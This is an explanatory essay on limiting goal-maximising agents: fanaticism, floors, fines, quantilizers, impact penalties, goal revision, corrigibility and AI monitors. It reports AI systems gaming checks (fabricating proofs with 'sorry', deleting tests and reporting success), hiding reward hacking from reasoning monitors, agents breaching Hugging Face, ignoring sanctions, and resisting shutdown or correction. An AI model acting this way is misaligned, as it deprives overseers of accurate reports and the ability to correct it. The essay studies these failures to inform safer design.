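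FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes a report from the sentencing in which Judge Kaplan described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life". The judge also said that Bankman-Fried knew his trading firm was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas, and that this money was not his to use. The interview does not show that his views on risk led to the fraud, since many people commit fraud without a theory of expected value. But the judge's remark about the customers' money describes a side constraint, because taking the money would have been wrong even if every investment had paid off.

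### Tiny chances of enormous value

The difficulty remains even if one refuses Cowen's game. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) considers a donor with $2,000. She can give it to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria, or to research that has a minuscule chance of letting infinitely many happy minds run on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. Maximising expected value favours the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. It also favours the research if the number of minds is finite but large enough. Wilkinson uses *fanaticism* to mean the view that for any modest good and any probability above zero, however small, there is a finite prize so large that having that chance of it is better than having the modest good for certain.

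Wilkinson defends this view without assuming that people should maximise expected value. Compared with saving one life for certain, a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better. Lowering the probability by another millionth of itself, in return for vastly more lives, seems better again. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every step is an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, then this final gamble is better than saving one life for certain. The steps are so small that it is hard to say which one to refuse, whereas each step in Cowen's game is easy to refuse because it puts 49% of the remaining chance at risk.

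Wilkinson accepts that someone could reject one of the steps, and he offers further arguments to show what they would then have to accept. One is that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Suppose someone avoids fanaticism by giving the world a score of n/(n + 1), where n is the number of good lives ever lived. The score can never reach 1, so if the odds are long enough, no prize justifies the gamble. She must choose between saving one life for certain and a 50% chance of saving three. If nobody else has ever had a good life, the certain rescue scores 0.5 and the gamble averages 0.375. If ten ancient Egyptians had good lives, the certain rescue scores 0.917 and the gamble averages 0.919. Her better choice therefore depends on how many Egyptians had good lives, although nothing she does can affect them.

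The opposing intuition is also strong. Tarsney describes a choice between a hundred happy years for certain and a gamble that offers one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of an even better life and otherwise instant death. Hardly anyone would take the gamble, however good the better life was. Wilkinson replies that people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. That is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about a 1% chance, but a weaker reason to distrust them about Tarsney's gamble, where the chance is so small that treating it as zero is almost exactly right.

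Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, dispute Wilkinson's case, and Cross and colleagues describe their article as a direct rebuttal. Bottomley and Williamson also argue, in *Rational risk-aversion* (2024), that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, forbids a range of reasonable attitudes to risk. If they are right, refusing a long shot need not be irrational. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, defends fanaticism only for rescues, and suggests that our reluctance to act on it may often be justified even if it is true.

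This dispute matters for a maximiser because V might have no upper limit. If V ranges only from 0 to 1, no prize can be large enough to make up for every low probability of winning it. But limiting V has a drawback, as the example of the Egyptians shows, so it is not an obvious correction that everyone should accept.

### Following rules instead of calculating

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have a more practical answer to most of these worries. They argue that a good maximiser would follow rules such as keeping promises, telling the truth and not stealing, because people who calculate each such decision from scratch usually get worse results.

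Bankman-Fried gave a good example in the same interview. He had no objection in principle to eating an animal that had lived a happy life. But deciding what to eat at every meal was exhausting, and for six months he kept ending up with a steak and cheese sandwich. He succeeded only when he adopted the simple rule of not eating meat. The rule excluded some meals he thought were harmless, but he did better by his own standard when he followed it.

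Rules help most when exceptions are rare. Suppose that one promise in a hundred would do ten units of good if broken, and each of the others would do ten units of harm. An agent judges each case and breaks the promise whenever that seems best. Someone who always keeps promises scores zero.

| How often the agent judges correctly | Promises rightly broken, per 100 | Promises wrongly broken, per 100 | Net good |
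|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | −90 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.099 | +9 |

If one promise in a hundred should be broken, an agent that judges correctly nine times out of ten should have kept about 92% of the promises it breaks. It has to be right more than 99% of the time to make fewer mistakes than someone who keeps every promise. People who stand to gain from breaking a promise are unlikely to be that accurate.

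This reply depends on the distinction between a *standard*, which determines how well things have gone, and a *decision rule*, which someone follows when choosing. For someone with insomnia, a night is successful if she sleeps, but trying hard to fall asleep keeps her awake, so she does better to read a dull book. Similarly, V could be the correct standard for judging a council's work even if "choose whatever produces the most V" is a bad rule for the councillors to follow.

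Anyone who gives this reply therefore concedes a good deal. According to the simple argument, any avoidable harm shows V to be wrong. But if councillors with the right V do harm because they calculate badly, they need to calculate less, and changing V won't help. Karnofsky also doubts that the case for ordinary rules is convincing enough to restrain everyone who wants to maximise. When he wrote his essay, two months before FTX collapsed, he thought effective altruists mostly avoided the dangers he described, but he was less reassured after the collapse.

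Rules also raise the old puzzle of why someone should keep a promise when she is quite sure that breaking it would do more good, if good results are the only reason for keeping promises. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called sticking to a rule in such cases "rule worship". But if she drops the rule whenever she feels sure, she is back to calculating, and feeling sure does not mean she is right 99% of the time.

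The agent in the last row of the table really is that accurate, so the argument from bad calculation gives it no reason to follow the rule. A much more capable agent could therefore have less reason to keep its word than an ordinary person. It might still keep its promises so that people would trust it, but only while their trust was worth more to it than what it could gain by breaking one. The people relying on it could not check its calculations, so they would find it hard to tell an agent that was right 99.9% of the time from an equally confident one that was right 90% of the time.

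## Limits on how hard a goal is pursued

People who cannot check an agent's calculations can still limit how it acts on them. They can rule out some of its options or make it stop searching before it finds the one with the highest score. Such limits are attractive because nobody has to write down everything that matters. But someone has to decide how strict each limit should be, and a poor choice can make either the limit or the agent useless.

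### Floors

A floor is a constraint that keeps an attribute from falling below a set amount. In the content-ranking system, where the squares of revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being can add up to at most 100, an agent that maximised only revenue and engagement ended with a total utility of 14.14. Suppose the designers require at least 3 units each of diversity and well-being. The squares of these amounts take 18 of the 100. The agent splits the other 82 equally between revenue and engagement, which gives it √41, or 6.40, of each and raises total utility to 18.81.

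| Floor on both diversity and well-being | Revenue and engagement (each) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 16.00 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 16.00 |

A floor of 1 adds nearly 2 units of utility and lowers the agent's own objective by only 0.14 units. The designers don't need to know the best level, since any floor from 1 to 7 leaves users' utility at or above its starting value of 16.

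They do need to know what to protect. If they set a floor of 3 for diversity but none for well-being, the agent drives well-being to zero and utility ends at 16.49. So a list of constraints can be incomplete, just as an objective can.

A maximiser also goes as far as every limit allows. With floors of 3, it provides exactly 3 units of well-being because any more would reduce its revenue, so the level the designers meant as a bare minimum becomes the normal one. Giving up one more unit of well-being at that point would bring the agent about half a unit of its objective, so it gains from any error in how the designers measure well-being. If their survey overstates well-being by 2 units, a floor of 3 guarantees only 1 unit.

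*OPAL* (2026) tested constraints on coding agents assigned to reduce the computation needed to process libraries of computer-checked proofs. An agent can cheat by removing a proof's content. In one episode, an agent replaced a proof with "sorry", which the proof language Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof, so there was almost nothing left to process. The researchers compared 30 episodes in which they enforced a set of rules, 30 in which the rules were only advice, and 30 with no rules.

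| Rules | Results accepted | Fabricated | Genuine | Median change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced | 26 | 0 | 26 | −20.3% |
| Advice only | 27 | 2 | 25 | −12.5% |
| None | 27 | 13 | 14 | −32.6% |

Enforcing the rules left zero fabricated results by definition, since "fabricated" meant any accepted result that the enforced rules would have rejected. The number of genuine results is more informative. Enforcement nearly doubled it, from 14 to 26, and advice did almost as well. Judged only by median saving, the agents with no rules looked best, although almost half of their accepted results were fabricated.

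### Fines

A fine leaves an agent free to break a rule if it accepts the penalty, whereas a constraint removes the option. Suppose an agent would gain 10 units by breaking a rule, but has a 20% chance of being caught and losing 40. The expected fine is 8, so the agent still gains 2 on average by breaking the rule. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) restates the general principle from the economics of law enforcement that a sanction deters misconduct when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Fines have the advantage of letting someone break a minor rule when a great deal depends on it, as when a parent accepts a parking ticket to get a sick child to hospital.

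In the example, any fine above 50 would make the violation unprofitable on average. However, *TAP* (2026) explains why a bigger fine can fail to prevent misconduct in AI training. In GRPO, a common training method, an agent attempts the same task several times. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's spread.

Suppose eight attempts all skip a safety check. Seven cause no violation and earn 1 point each, and the eighth causes a violation. The eighth scores about 2.6 standard deviations below average whether the penalty is 10 points or 1,000, because a larger penalty widens the spread in proportion. In groups with no violations, the penalty has no effect, and attempts that skip the check score slightly higher than those that perform it. When the researchers multiplied the penalties by 4 and by 8, most episodes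 in risky settings still ended in a violation, and the agent rarely checked before acting. They concluded that training has to compare behaviours by something other than their average reward.

Language models can also ignore penalties that their instructions state plainly. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining to answer scores 0, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that models kept answering most questions, so their scores collapsed. In several cases a model could have avoided a loss by acting on the confidence it reported.

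A fine deters an agent only if the agent wants to avoid it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated a society of AI agents in which some committed crimes and received sanctions. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept committing crimes. Its instructions were to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Across the sanctioned agents, the median time to the next crime was one hour of game time. These results are mostly evidence about one badly instructed agent, but a company that relies on fines would need to know that none of its agents responds to them as Anchor responded to sanctions.

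### Diminishing returns

Designers can also build moderation into the objective. Suppose a council has 100 hectares to divide between solar panels and parks. If it scores each hectare of solar panels at 3 points and each hectare of park at 2, the highest score comes from covering everything with panels. Now suppose that returns diminish, so that the score is

3√(solar hectares) + 2√(park hectares)

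The best plan is then 69 hectares of panels and 31 of park. It includes park because the first hectare of park adds 2 points, while the hundredth hectare of panels would add only 0.15. The council therefore keeps almost a third of the land green even when it pursues the highest possible score.

Diminishing returns protect only the values the formula includes, and a large weight on one value can still leave little of the others. If the council weighted solar panels at 30, it would keep less than half a hectare of park. Diminishing returns also work only if the agent responds to its objective. In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to one total even though diminishing returns were built in.

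Several imperfect measures of the same thing can also be safer than one. When the council compared power stations, it had to halve each estimate to allow for error. If four engineers make independent estimates and the council averages them, the variance of the error falls to a quarter. A proposal with an average estimate of 4 then has an expected true value of 3.2 instead of 2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining reward models reduces reward hacking in a similar way.

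If all four engineers forget to account for the fish, the average will leave out the fish too. Neth makes the general point that all the proxies in a set can miss a value that nobody knows how to measure.

### Accepting what is good enough

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, even if a better one exists. If the council wants a tenth more electricity, it can stop looking once it finds a plan that provides that much. But the rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the council chooses. A dam that floods the valley and triples output is as acceptable as a few new turbines, so the valley is safe only if the council happens to consider the turbines first.

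A satisficer that wants to be confident of getting its extra tenth may even have a reason to prefer the dam, because aiming for far more leaves a wider margin for mistakes. *New paper* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, mentions the related objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its job, since maximising is an extremely effective way to reach a threshold. Modest goals can also bring an agent into conflict with people. An agent that wanted only a tenth more power could still gain by preventing residents from challenging its plan in court.

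*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds to language models. The system looks for the response that does best on its main goal among those that reach a set score on secondary goals such as harmlessness. About 90% of responses that scored above −12, on a scale from −36 to 0, were harmless, which the paper offers as evidence that a threshold is often enough. But the remaining 10% or so were harmful, which would be far too many for a system that advised people about medicines. The system also still maximises its main goal, so its thresholds are floors on the secondary goals. This makes it more like Mary, who wanted as much as she could get within limits, than Suzy, who was content with enough.

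### Charging for side effects

Floors and thresholds require someone to name what needs protection. A more ambitious approach is to penalise large changes of any kind. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) tried to define "low impact" in general, so that even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal would not change the world extensively.

Later methods made the idea easier to calculate. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) summarises 2019 work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, which penalises an agent for making states of the world unreachable. For example, flooding a valley would bring a large penalty because nobody could get the old valley back, while parking a digger in it would bring almost none.

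Alex Turner's method, *attainable utility preservation*, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (total change in ability ÷ scale)

The designer sets the strength of the penalty by choosing λ. Each change is the difference between what the agent could achieve after the action and what it could achieve after doing nothing. The scale can be the total it could achieve after doing nothing.

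Suppose an agent has to find a site for a large battery, and the other goals are growing trees, hosting football and absorbing floodwater. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on each of these three goals, so the scale is their total, 30. Building on a park earns a reward of 8 and changes the three scores by a total of 20, while building on a car park earns 6 and changes them by a total of 3.

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Park | Car park | Do nothing | What the agent does |
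|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 0 | Builds on the park |
| 5 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 0 | Builds on the car park |
| 100 | −58.7 | −4.0 | 0 | Nothing |

The penalty protects the park even though no one told the agent that parks matter, but only if λ is in the right range. A large enough reward will still outweigh the penalty.

Turner's formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A machine that seized a data centre to work on a proof would become better at almost everything, so the formula would penalise the seizure heavily. The method therefore directly addresses the worry about instrumental convergence. However, it can miss harms that barely affect what an agent can do later. An agent that humiliates someone may be just as able to grow trees afterwards, so its penalty may be small.

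Designers also have to choose a baseline against which to measure the agent's changes to the world. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) discusses several. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it did not cause, which could give it a reason to stop other people from changing anything. If the baseline is a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent can reduce its penalty by undoing its own good work. For example, a robot that rescues a painting from a fire might collect its reward and then put the painting back in the fire. The paper follows Krakovna and Turner in comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the painting is safe, burning it would then count as a change. This baseline can still miss delayed harms, because once they are under way, they happen even if the agent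 does nothing.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested such a penalty on AI agents that asked one another for favours. Some of these, the trap favours, would harm an absent team. Penalising agents for harming that team reduced the harm rate on trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of all favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for them fell by the same amount. Nearly halving the harm seems worth a loss of seven percentage points, but almost a quarter of the trap favours still resulted in harm.

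### Stopping early

An agent that does well at first and badly later could simply stop in between. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to do so. The designer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy reward and the true one, which expresses how inaccurate the proxy could be. Training stops at the first step where

gain in proxy reward ÷ distance moved < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

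The cleaning robot's reward counts an hour of scrubbing and an hour of gliding equally, but its owner values only scrubbing. On a chart with scrubbing on one axis and gliding on the other, the two rewards point 45 degrees apart, and the rule stops training when the robot's reward rises by less than 1 per unit of distance. At first the robot increases both activities, and its reward rises by 1.41 per unit, so training continues. Once it reaches the battery limit, it starts swapping scrubbing for gliding, and its reward rises by only 0.45 per unit. Training stops there, with two hours of scrubbing. Without the rule, the robot would have ended with one hour.

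The robot could have scrubbed for three hours, though, so the owner loses a third of what was possible. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might start to fall, even if most of the others would keep rising.

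The guarantee also depends on θ. If the robot's designer had believed the two rewards were at most 18 degrees apart, training would have continued to the end and the owner would have had one hour of scrubbing. Designers can estimate θ if they have some expensive way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement.

Neth discusses a looser version called "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best proxy they have until they notice that things are getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. They don't need a formula, but they do need to tell whether things are getting better or worse. That can be hard when harm takes years to appear, or when something unrelated, such as a natural disaster, is also making life worse.

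### Choosing at random from the best ordinary options

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits the search for high-scoring options. It starts from ordinary options, such as the plans people usually propose, weighted by how often they propose them. It ranks these by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

Suppose q is 1%. The quantilizer discards the bottom 99% of ordinary plans and chooses among the rest in their usual proportions, so no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was before. In general,

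chance that the quantilizer picks a plan ≤ (chance that an ordinary person picks it) ÷ q

If 1 ordinary plan in 1,000 is disastrous, a quantilizer with q at 1% picks a disastrous plan at most 10% of the time. A maximiser always picks a disastrous plan if that plan has the highest score. The next table gives figures for different values of q, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.

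| Plans the agent picks from | Highest possible risk of disaster | Average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary plans | 0.1% | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 3.37 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible risk by ten but raises the score by less than the previous cut did, so most of the benefit comes while the risk is still low.

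Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard an agent pursues its goal, because careful training can miss spiked goals. In their railway example, an agent controls ten switches and gives its top score to the only one of the 1,024 settings that causes a crash. A maximiser would choose that setting, but an agent that picks at random from the top-scoring 10% of settings would crash the trains about 1% of the time.

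The bound doesn't protect against harms that are common among ordinary plans. If one plan in ten builds over the park, and those plans score highest, a quantilizer with q at 1% will always build over it. A quantilizer also won't find a cure for a disease if no ordinary plan would cure it.

Risks also build up over repeated choices. An agent that runs a 10% risk of disaster on each of ten independent decisions has a 65% chance of at least one disaster. MIRI notes that Taylor's original quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that the resulting policy can be computed efficiently, but it assumes that the hidden costs are independent.

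A satisficer might meet its goal by building a maximiser. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid this because people rarely build maximisers, so the option would hardly appear among the ordinary ones it chooses from. This argument is less reassuring now than it was in 2015, because people hand work to AI agents every day and a quantilizer that copied modern office workers might do the same.

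### How quantilizers have performed

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an early test in which agents were trained on recordings of people playing three simple games and given flawed scores to pursue. In a pinball game, for example, a maximiser could score points forever by trapping the ball so that it bounced between two bumpers. By the true measure, the quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three games, but in two of them they did somewhat worse than an agent that just imitated the recordings.

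Carey also proves that the guarantee needs a condition. If ordinary plans do an average of k units of hidden harm, a quantilizer does at most k/q units on average, provided that the score never understates a plan's true value. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

A simpler method, now common with language models, is to generate N responses and return the one with the highest score. According to *explained simply quantilizers*, this is almost as good as a quantilizer. If 1 response in 1,000 is disastrous, a sample of 100 contains a disastrous one about 9.5% of the time, close to the 10% limit on the risk from a quantilizer that picks from the top 1%. A sample of 10,000 almost certainly contains one.

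This method therefore becomes more like maximising as computing power gets cheaper. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that as N grows, the winning response looks less like a typical one, and its true quality can fall. The paper's remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any response that looks unusual. Like a quantilizer, this disfavours unfamiliar options, so it may also reject a response that is unusual because it is brilliant.

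### Narrower tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu would limit the job an AI is given as well as how hard it searches. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) argues that the trouble with current AI comes from how companies train it, not from its being too advanced. Companies reward models for user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores, and the models learn to cheat, flatter and sound overconfident. Acemoglu cites the reasoning of one of the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

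He also suspects that companies make things worse by retraining a whole general-purpose model for each new task, because learning to score well at one task may distort how the model does everything else. He admits that nobody can be sure, since the models are hard to understand. He proposes using simpler metrics that are harder to game and confining each model to a clearly defined field, such as legal work.

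A narrow field gives an agent fewer strange options to find, and people who know the field can recognise a bad result. But even a simple metric can be gamed, as happened when Hanoi's officials counted rat tails. A narrow goal can also have wide effects. The hypothetical agent that ran an electricity grid had one job, and it did that job by loosening the safety thresholds. It would have been harmless if it could not have changed them. Acemoglu's proposal is therefore strongest if "narrow" applies to what a model can access as well as to its purpose.

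### Whether limited agents lose out

A company that limits its agents may lose to one that doesn't. For example, two firms might compete for the same contracts, with one picking from the top 10% of ordinary plans and the other always taking the best of a million. The second should usually win if the plans are scored accurately.

When they are not, the unlimited firm can do worse, as the council did when it accepted only the power stations with the highest estimates. A firm that searched less hard would then have better plans, but it would gain only if its customers could tell. In *OPAL*, the agents with no rules produced fewer genuine results but a larger median saving, so a customer who saw only that figure would have hired them. Restraint puts a firm at the greatest disadvantage when buyers rely on the same flawed measure as the agents.

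Limits also differ in how much they sacrifice. Few companies would choose early stopping if it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward, whereas enforcing the rules in *OPAL* lost no genuine results. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* found that picking the best of N responses gains nearly as much reward as any method could for a given departure from the original model, while three widely used training methods fall well short. However, generating so many responses is expensive.

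Companies are more likely to keep an expensive limit if their rivals have to keep it too. Even then, they would have to resist loosening it gradually. An engineer who moves a quantilizer from the top 10% of plans to the top 1% will see better scores the same day. The change also makes a disaster ten times as likely, but that disaster may not happen for years.

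## Whether automation can catch and correct a bad goal

Someone who reviewed the engineer's settings every week could reverse the change long before it led to a disaster. A company that can't spare anyone for this could automate the review, just as it automated the work. Automation can therefore make a bad goal more harmful or help people correct it.

Automating a bad goal does more harm mainly because a program works faster than a person. Suppose a clerk approves building permits under a rule that gives the wrong answer in one case out of 100. If he handles 20 permits a day and his manager checks the results after ten days, he has made about two mistakes. A program that handles 20,000 a day would have made about 2,000 in the same time. The clerk might also hesitate to approve a house on a flood plain, even if the rule allows it. Hanoi's officials learned that something was wrong with their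 bounty on rat tails when live rats without tails appeared in the city, but a machine that only counted tails would have kept paying.

Speed also helps with checking. The manager might have time to read 50 of the program's decisions, while a second program could read all 200,000 and show her the most unusual ones. This helps only if she can still change the rule.

### Revising the goal at intervals

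The unlimited losses that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved come from pursuing one incomplete goal forever. They also study a version of their model in which people can change the goal at regular intervals:

1. People look at how much of each attribute there is now.
2. They work out which attributes have the highest sensitivity, meaning the most utility per unit of resource.
3. They give the agent a goal that includes only those attributes, or they switch it off.
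4. The agent pursues that goal until the next review.

Each of these goals leaves things out, as the original did. But the theorem shows that people's utility rises with the agent's score as long as the world stays close to how it was at the last review. The agent moves resources from the attributes its goal omits to the ones it includes, which at first yield more per unit of resource. As it moves more, diminishing returns eventually make this a bad trade.

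The content-ranking system shows how much timing matters. It starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. Suppose it adds one unit a month to each of the two attributes in its goal and takes equally from the other two. At each review, the designers choose the two attributes with the highest sensitivity for the goal, which here are the two scarcest.

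| Time between reviews | Utility at each review |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 17.56, 18.81, 19.66, 20 (then they switch it off) |
| 3 months | 19.66, 16, 19.66, 16, and so on |
| 1 year | 14.14 every time |

With monthly reviews, the designers see after four months that all four attributes are equal, and they stop at the best possible state. With quarterly reviews, revenue and engagement are still the scarcest after three months, so they leave the goal alone, and by the sixth month the system has passed the best state. They then switch the goal to diversity and well-being, and the system overshoots in the other direction. With yearly reviews, the system swings from one extreme to the other.

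Designers who knew how fast the system worked could do better. On the quarterly schedule they would stop at 19.66, and on the yearly one they would never start it. The guarantee depends on how far the agent can move between reviews, so an agent that works ten times as fast needs reviews ten times as often.

It also depends on the agent not wasting anything. If the agent might wipe out all the diversity for a penny of revenue, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which reduces one attribute only when doing so increases another that its goal includes.

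To choose the goal, people must also think of every attribute and compare their sensitivities, even for attributes as hard to measure as community well-being. If nobody at the council's reviews thinks of the fish, the goal will never include them. Frequent revision spares people from writing a complete goal, but they still need to understand what they care about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee the best possible outcome if the agent also leaves everything outside its goal alone. At each review, people then set its goal to include the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one. In the ranking system, the first pair might be revenue, at 1, and diversity, at 7. Because its goal includes both, the agent stops trading one for the other when each reaches 5. It then does the same with engagement and well-being, and utility rises from 16 to 18 to 20. Even yearly reviews would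 do no harm, since the agent would wait between them. But it is hard to build an agent that leaves alone things nobody has listed, as the penalties for side effects showed.

### Repeated revision in practice

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested a similar process on a small language model. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the model's latest answers, trained a new reward model on them, and trained the language model against it. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges.

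Revising the reward model over several rounds reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the judge's score eventually fell below zero as the language model moved further from where it had started. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distances, as long as the researchers restarted the language model from its original version each time. Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

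When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, a better reward often failed to undo the damage. The average score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. Blending each round's model with the one it had started from worked better on average, but did not fix the runs that had gone most wrong. A developer can go back to an earlier copy of a language model, losing whatever it has learned since, but a council cannot restore a flooded valley this way.

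Developers can also revise a reward without replacing it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a faulty, human-written reward.

### Agents that resist revision

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent doesn't stop people from changing its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) explains why it might stop them. Almost any goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it, so the agent has a reason to resist the change, which is an example of instrumental convergence. People may need to change a goal because they specified it wrongly, the agent learned it wrongly, or they now want something else.

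Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if it gives the agent no reason to avoid changes that people send through agreed channels. Simple incentives don't achieve this. In one example, an agent has to reach a target, and its path crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. It can also detour to a button that disables these requests. If designers forbid the agent to refuse a request, it has a reason to press the button first, and if they reward it for accepting, it has a reason to trigger requests on purpose.

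Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse without penalty, so the button serves no purpose. The designers then score each action as if the agent had refused, and add a small bonus for accepting. For example, reaching the target might earn 10 points, the detour might lose 1 and accepting might add 0.1, with a request coming half the time.

| What the agent does | Score under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
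|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there and refuses requests | 10 | 10 |
| Goes straight there and accepts requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Presses the button first and refuses requests | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button first and accepts requests | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the new goal, the best choice is to go straight to the target and accept any request. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal without reducing performance, and it also worked in small grid worlds. Instructions based on the idea greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down.

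The proof assumes that the agent has the new goal, but training that fails to instil the original goal could fail to instil this one too. The agent might also still block changes when it can do so without giving anything up, so Hudson recommends designing the channel so that blocking it always requires some sacrifice. Even a perfectly corrigible agent would accept a bad revision as readily as a good one.

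### A checker is also a proxy

If faster agents need more frequent reviews, people will eventually need machines to do the reviewing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical setup in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that GPT-4o could usefully monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking in coding tasks. Reading the stronger model's reasoning could be far more effective than looking only at its actions and outputs.

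The checker's verdict is still only a proxy for whether the work is good. When the OpenAI researchers made it part of the reward, the agents became more capable and better behaved at low levels of optimisation, but with more optimisation they learned to hide their intentions. As often happens with proxies, optimising for the verdict helped at first, but here it also made the checker less useful for noticing the problem.

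Google found a similar effect in a small training run, separate from its production models, in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

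If hacks rose in step with those signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the run would have ended like this:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Hacking rose, and about four times as much of it was hidden. Yet a checker that relied on the model's admissions would have reported a fall in hacking of about a tenth, and one that searched for suspicious words would have reported a fall of 61%. When Google made the reasoning invisible in a comparable run, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions. These were small runs, and both the size of the effect and the rise in hacking may differ in a large model.

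Developers can avoid this by not basing a model's reward on the signal they use to check its behaviour. Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that they should never break this rule, because they would lose sight of misbehaviour when they most needed to see it. The rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such incidents at Anthropic, and warns that later models could inherit disguised reasoning if developers start training them on earlier models' reasoning. It adds that the safety claims in Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading models' reasoning.

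Even if developers keep the checker out of the reward, they can also end up selecting models that evade it. If they train models with twenty different methods and keep the one that sets off the fewest alarms, they may have picked the model that hides its hacking best. They could reduce this risk by keeping another checker that they use only at the end.

A checker that learns from rewards also needs a good goal. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models a solver that does the work and an auditor that inspects it. The person in charge wants the solver to follow the rules and the auditor to avoid wasting resources on unnecessary checks, and has to anticipate how both will react when choosing their rewards. Suppose the auditor loses 1 point for each audit and gains 20 for catching a violation. Auditing then gains points on average only if the solver breaks the rules more than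 5% of the time, so an auditor that only maximises points will stop checking before the violations stop. A larger reward for each catch would lower that threshold, but it could also encourage false accusations.

### Questioning the goal itself

Most of these checkers look for an agent that cheats on its task. The electricity council needs a different check, because it can dam the valley without breaking any rule. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes adding a layer to AI systems that checks, before they act, whether they should pursue a goal at all. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent told to clean up a repository (a project's store of code) deletes the tests and reports success. The repository looks tidier, but its owners have lost their way of finding faults.

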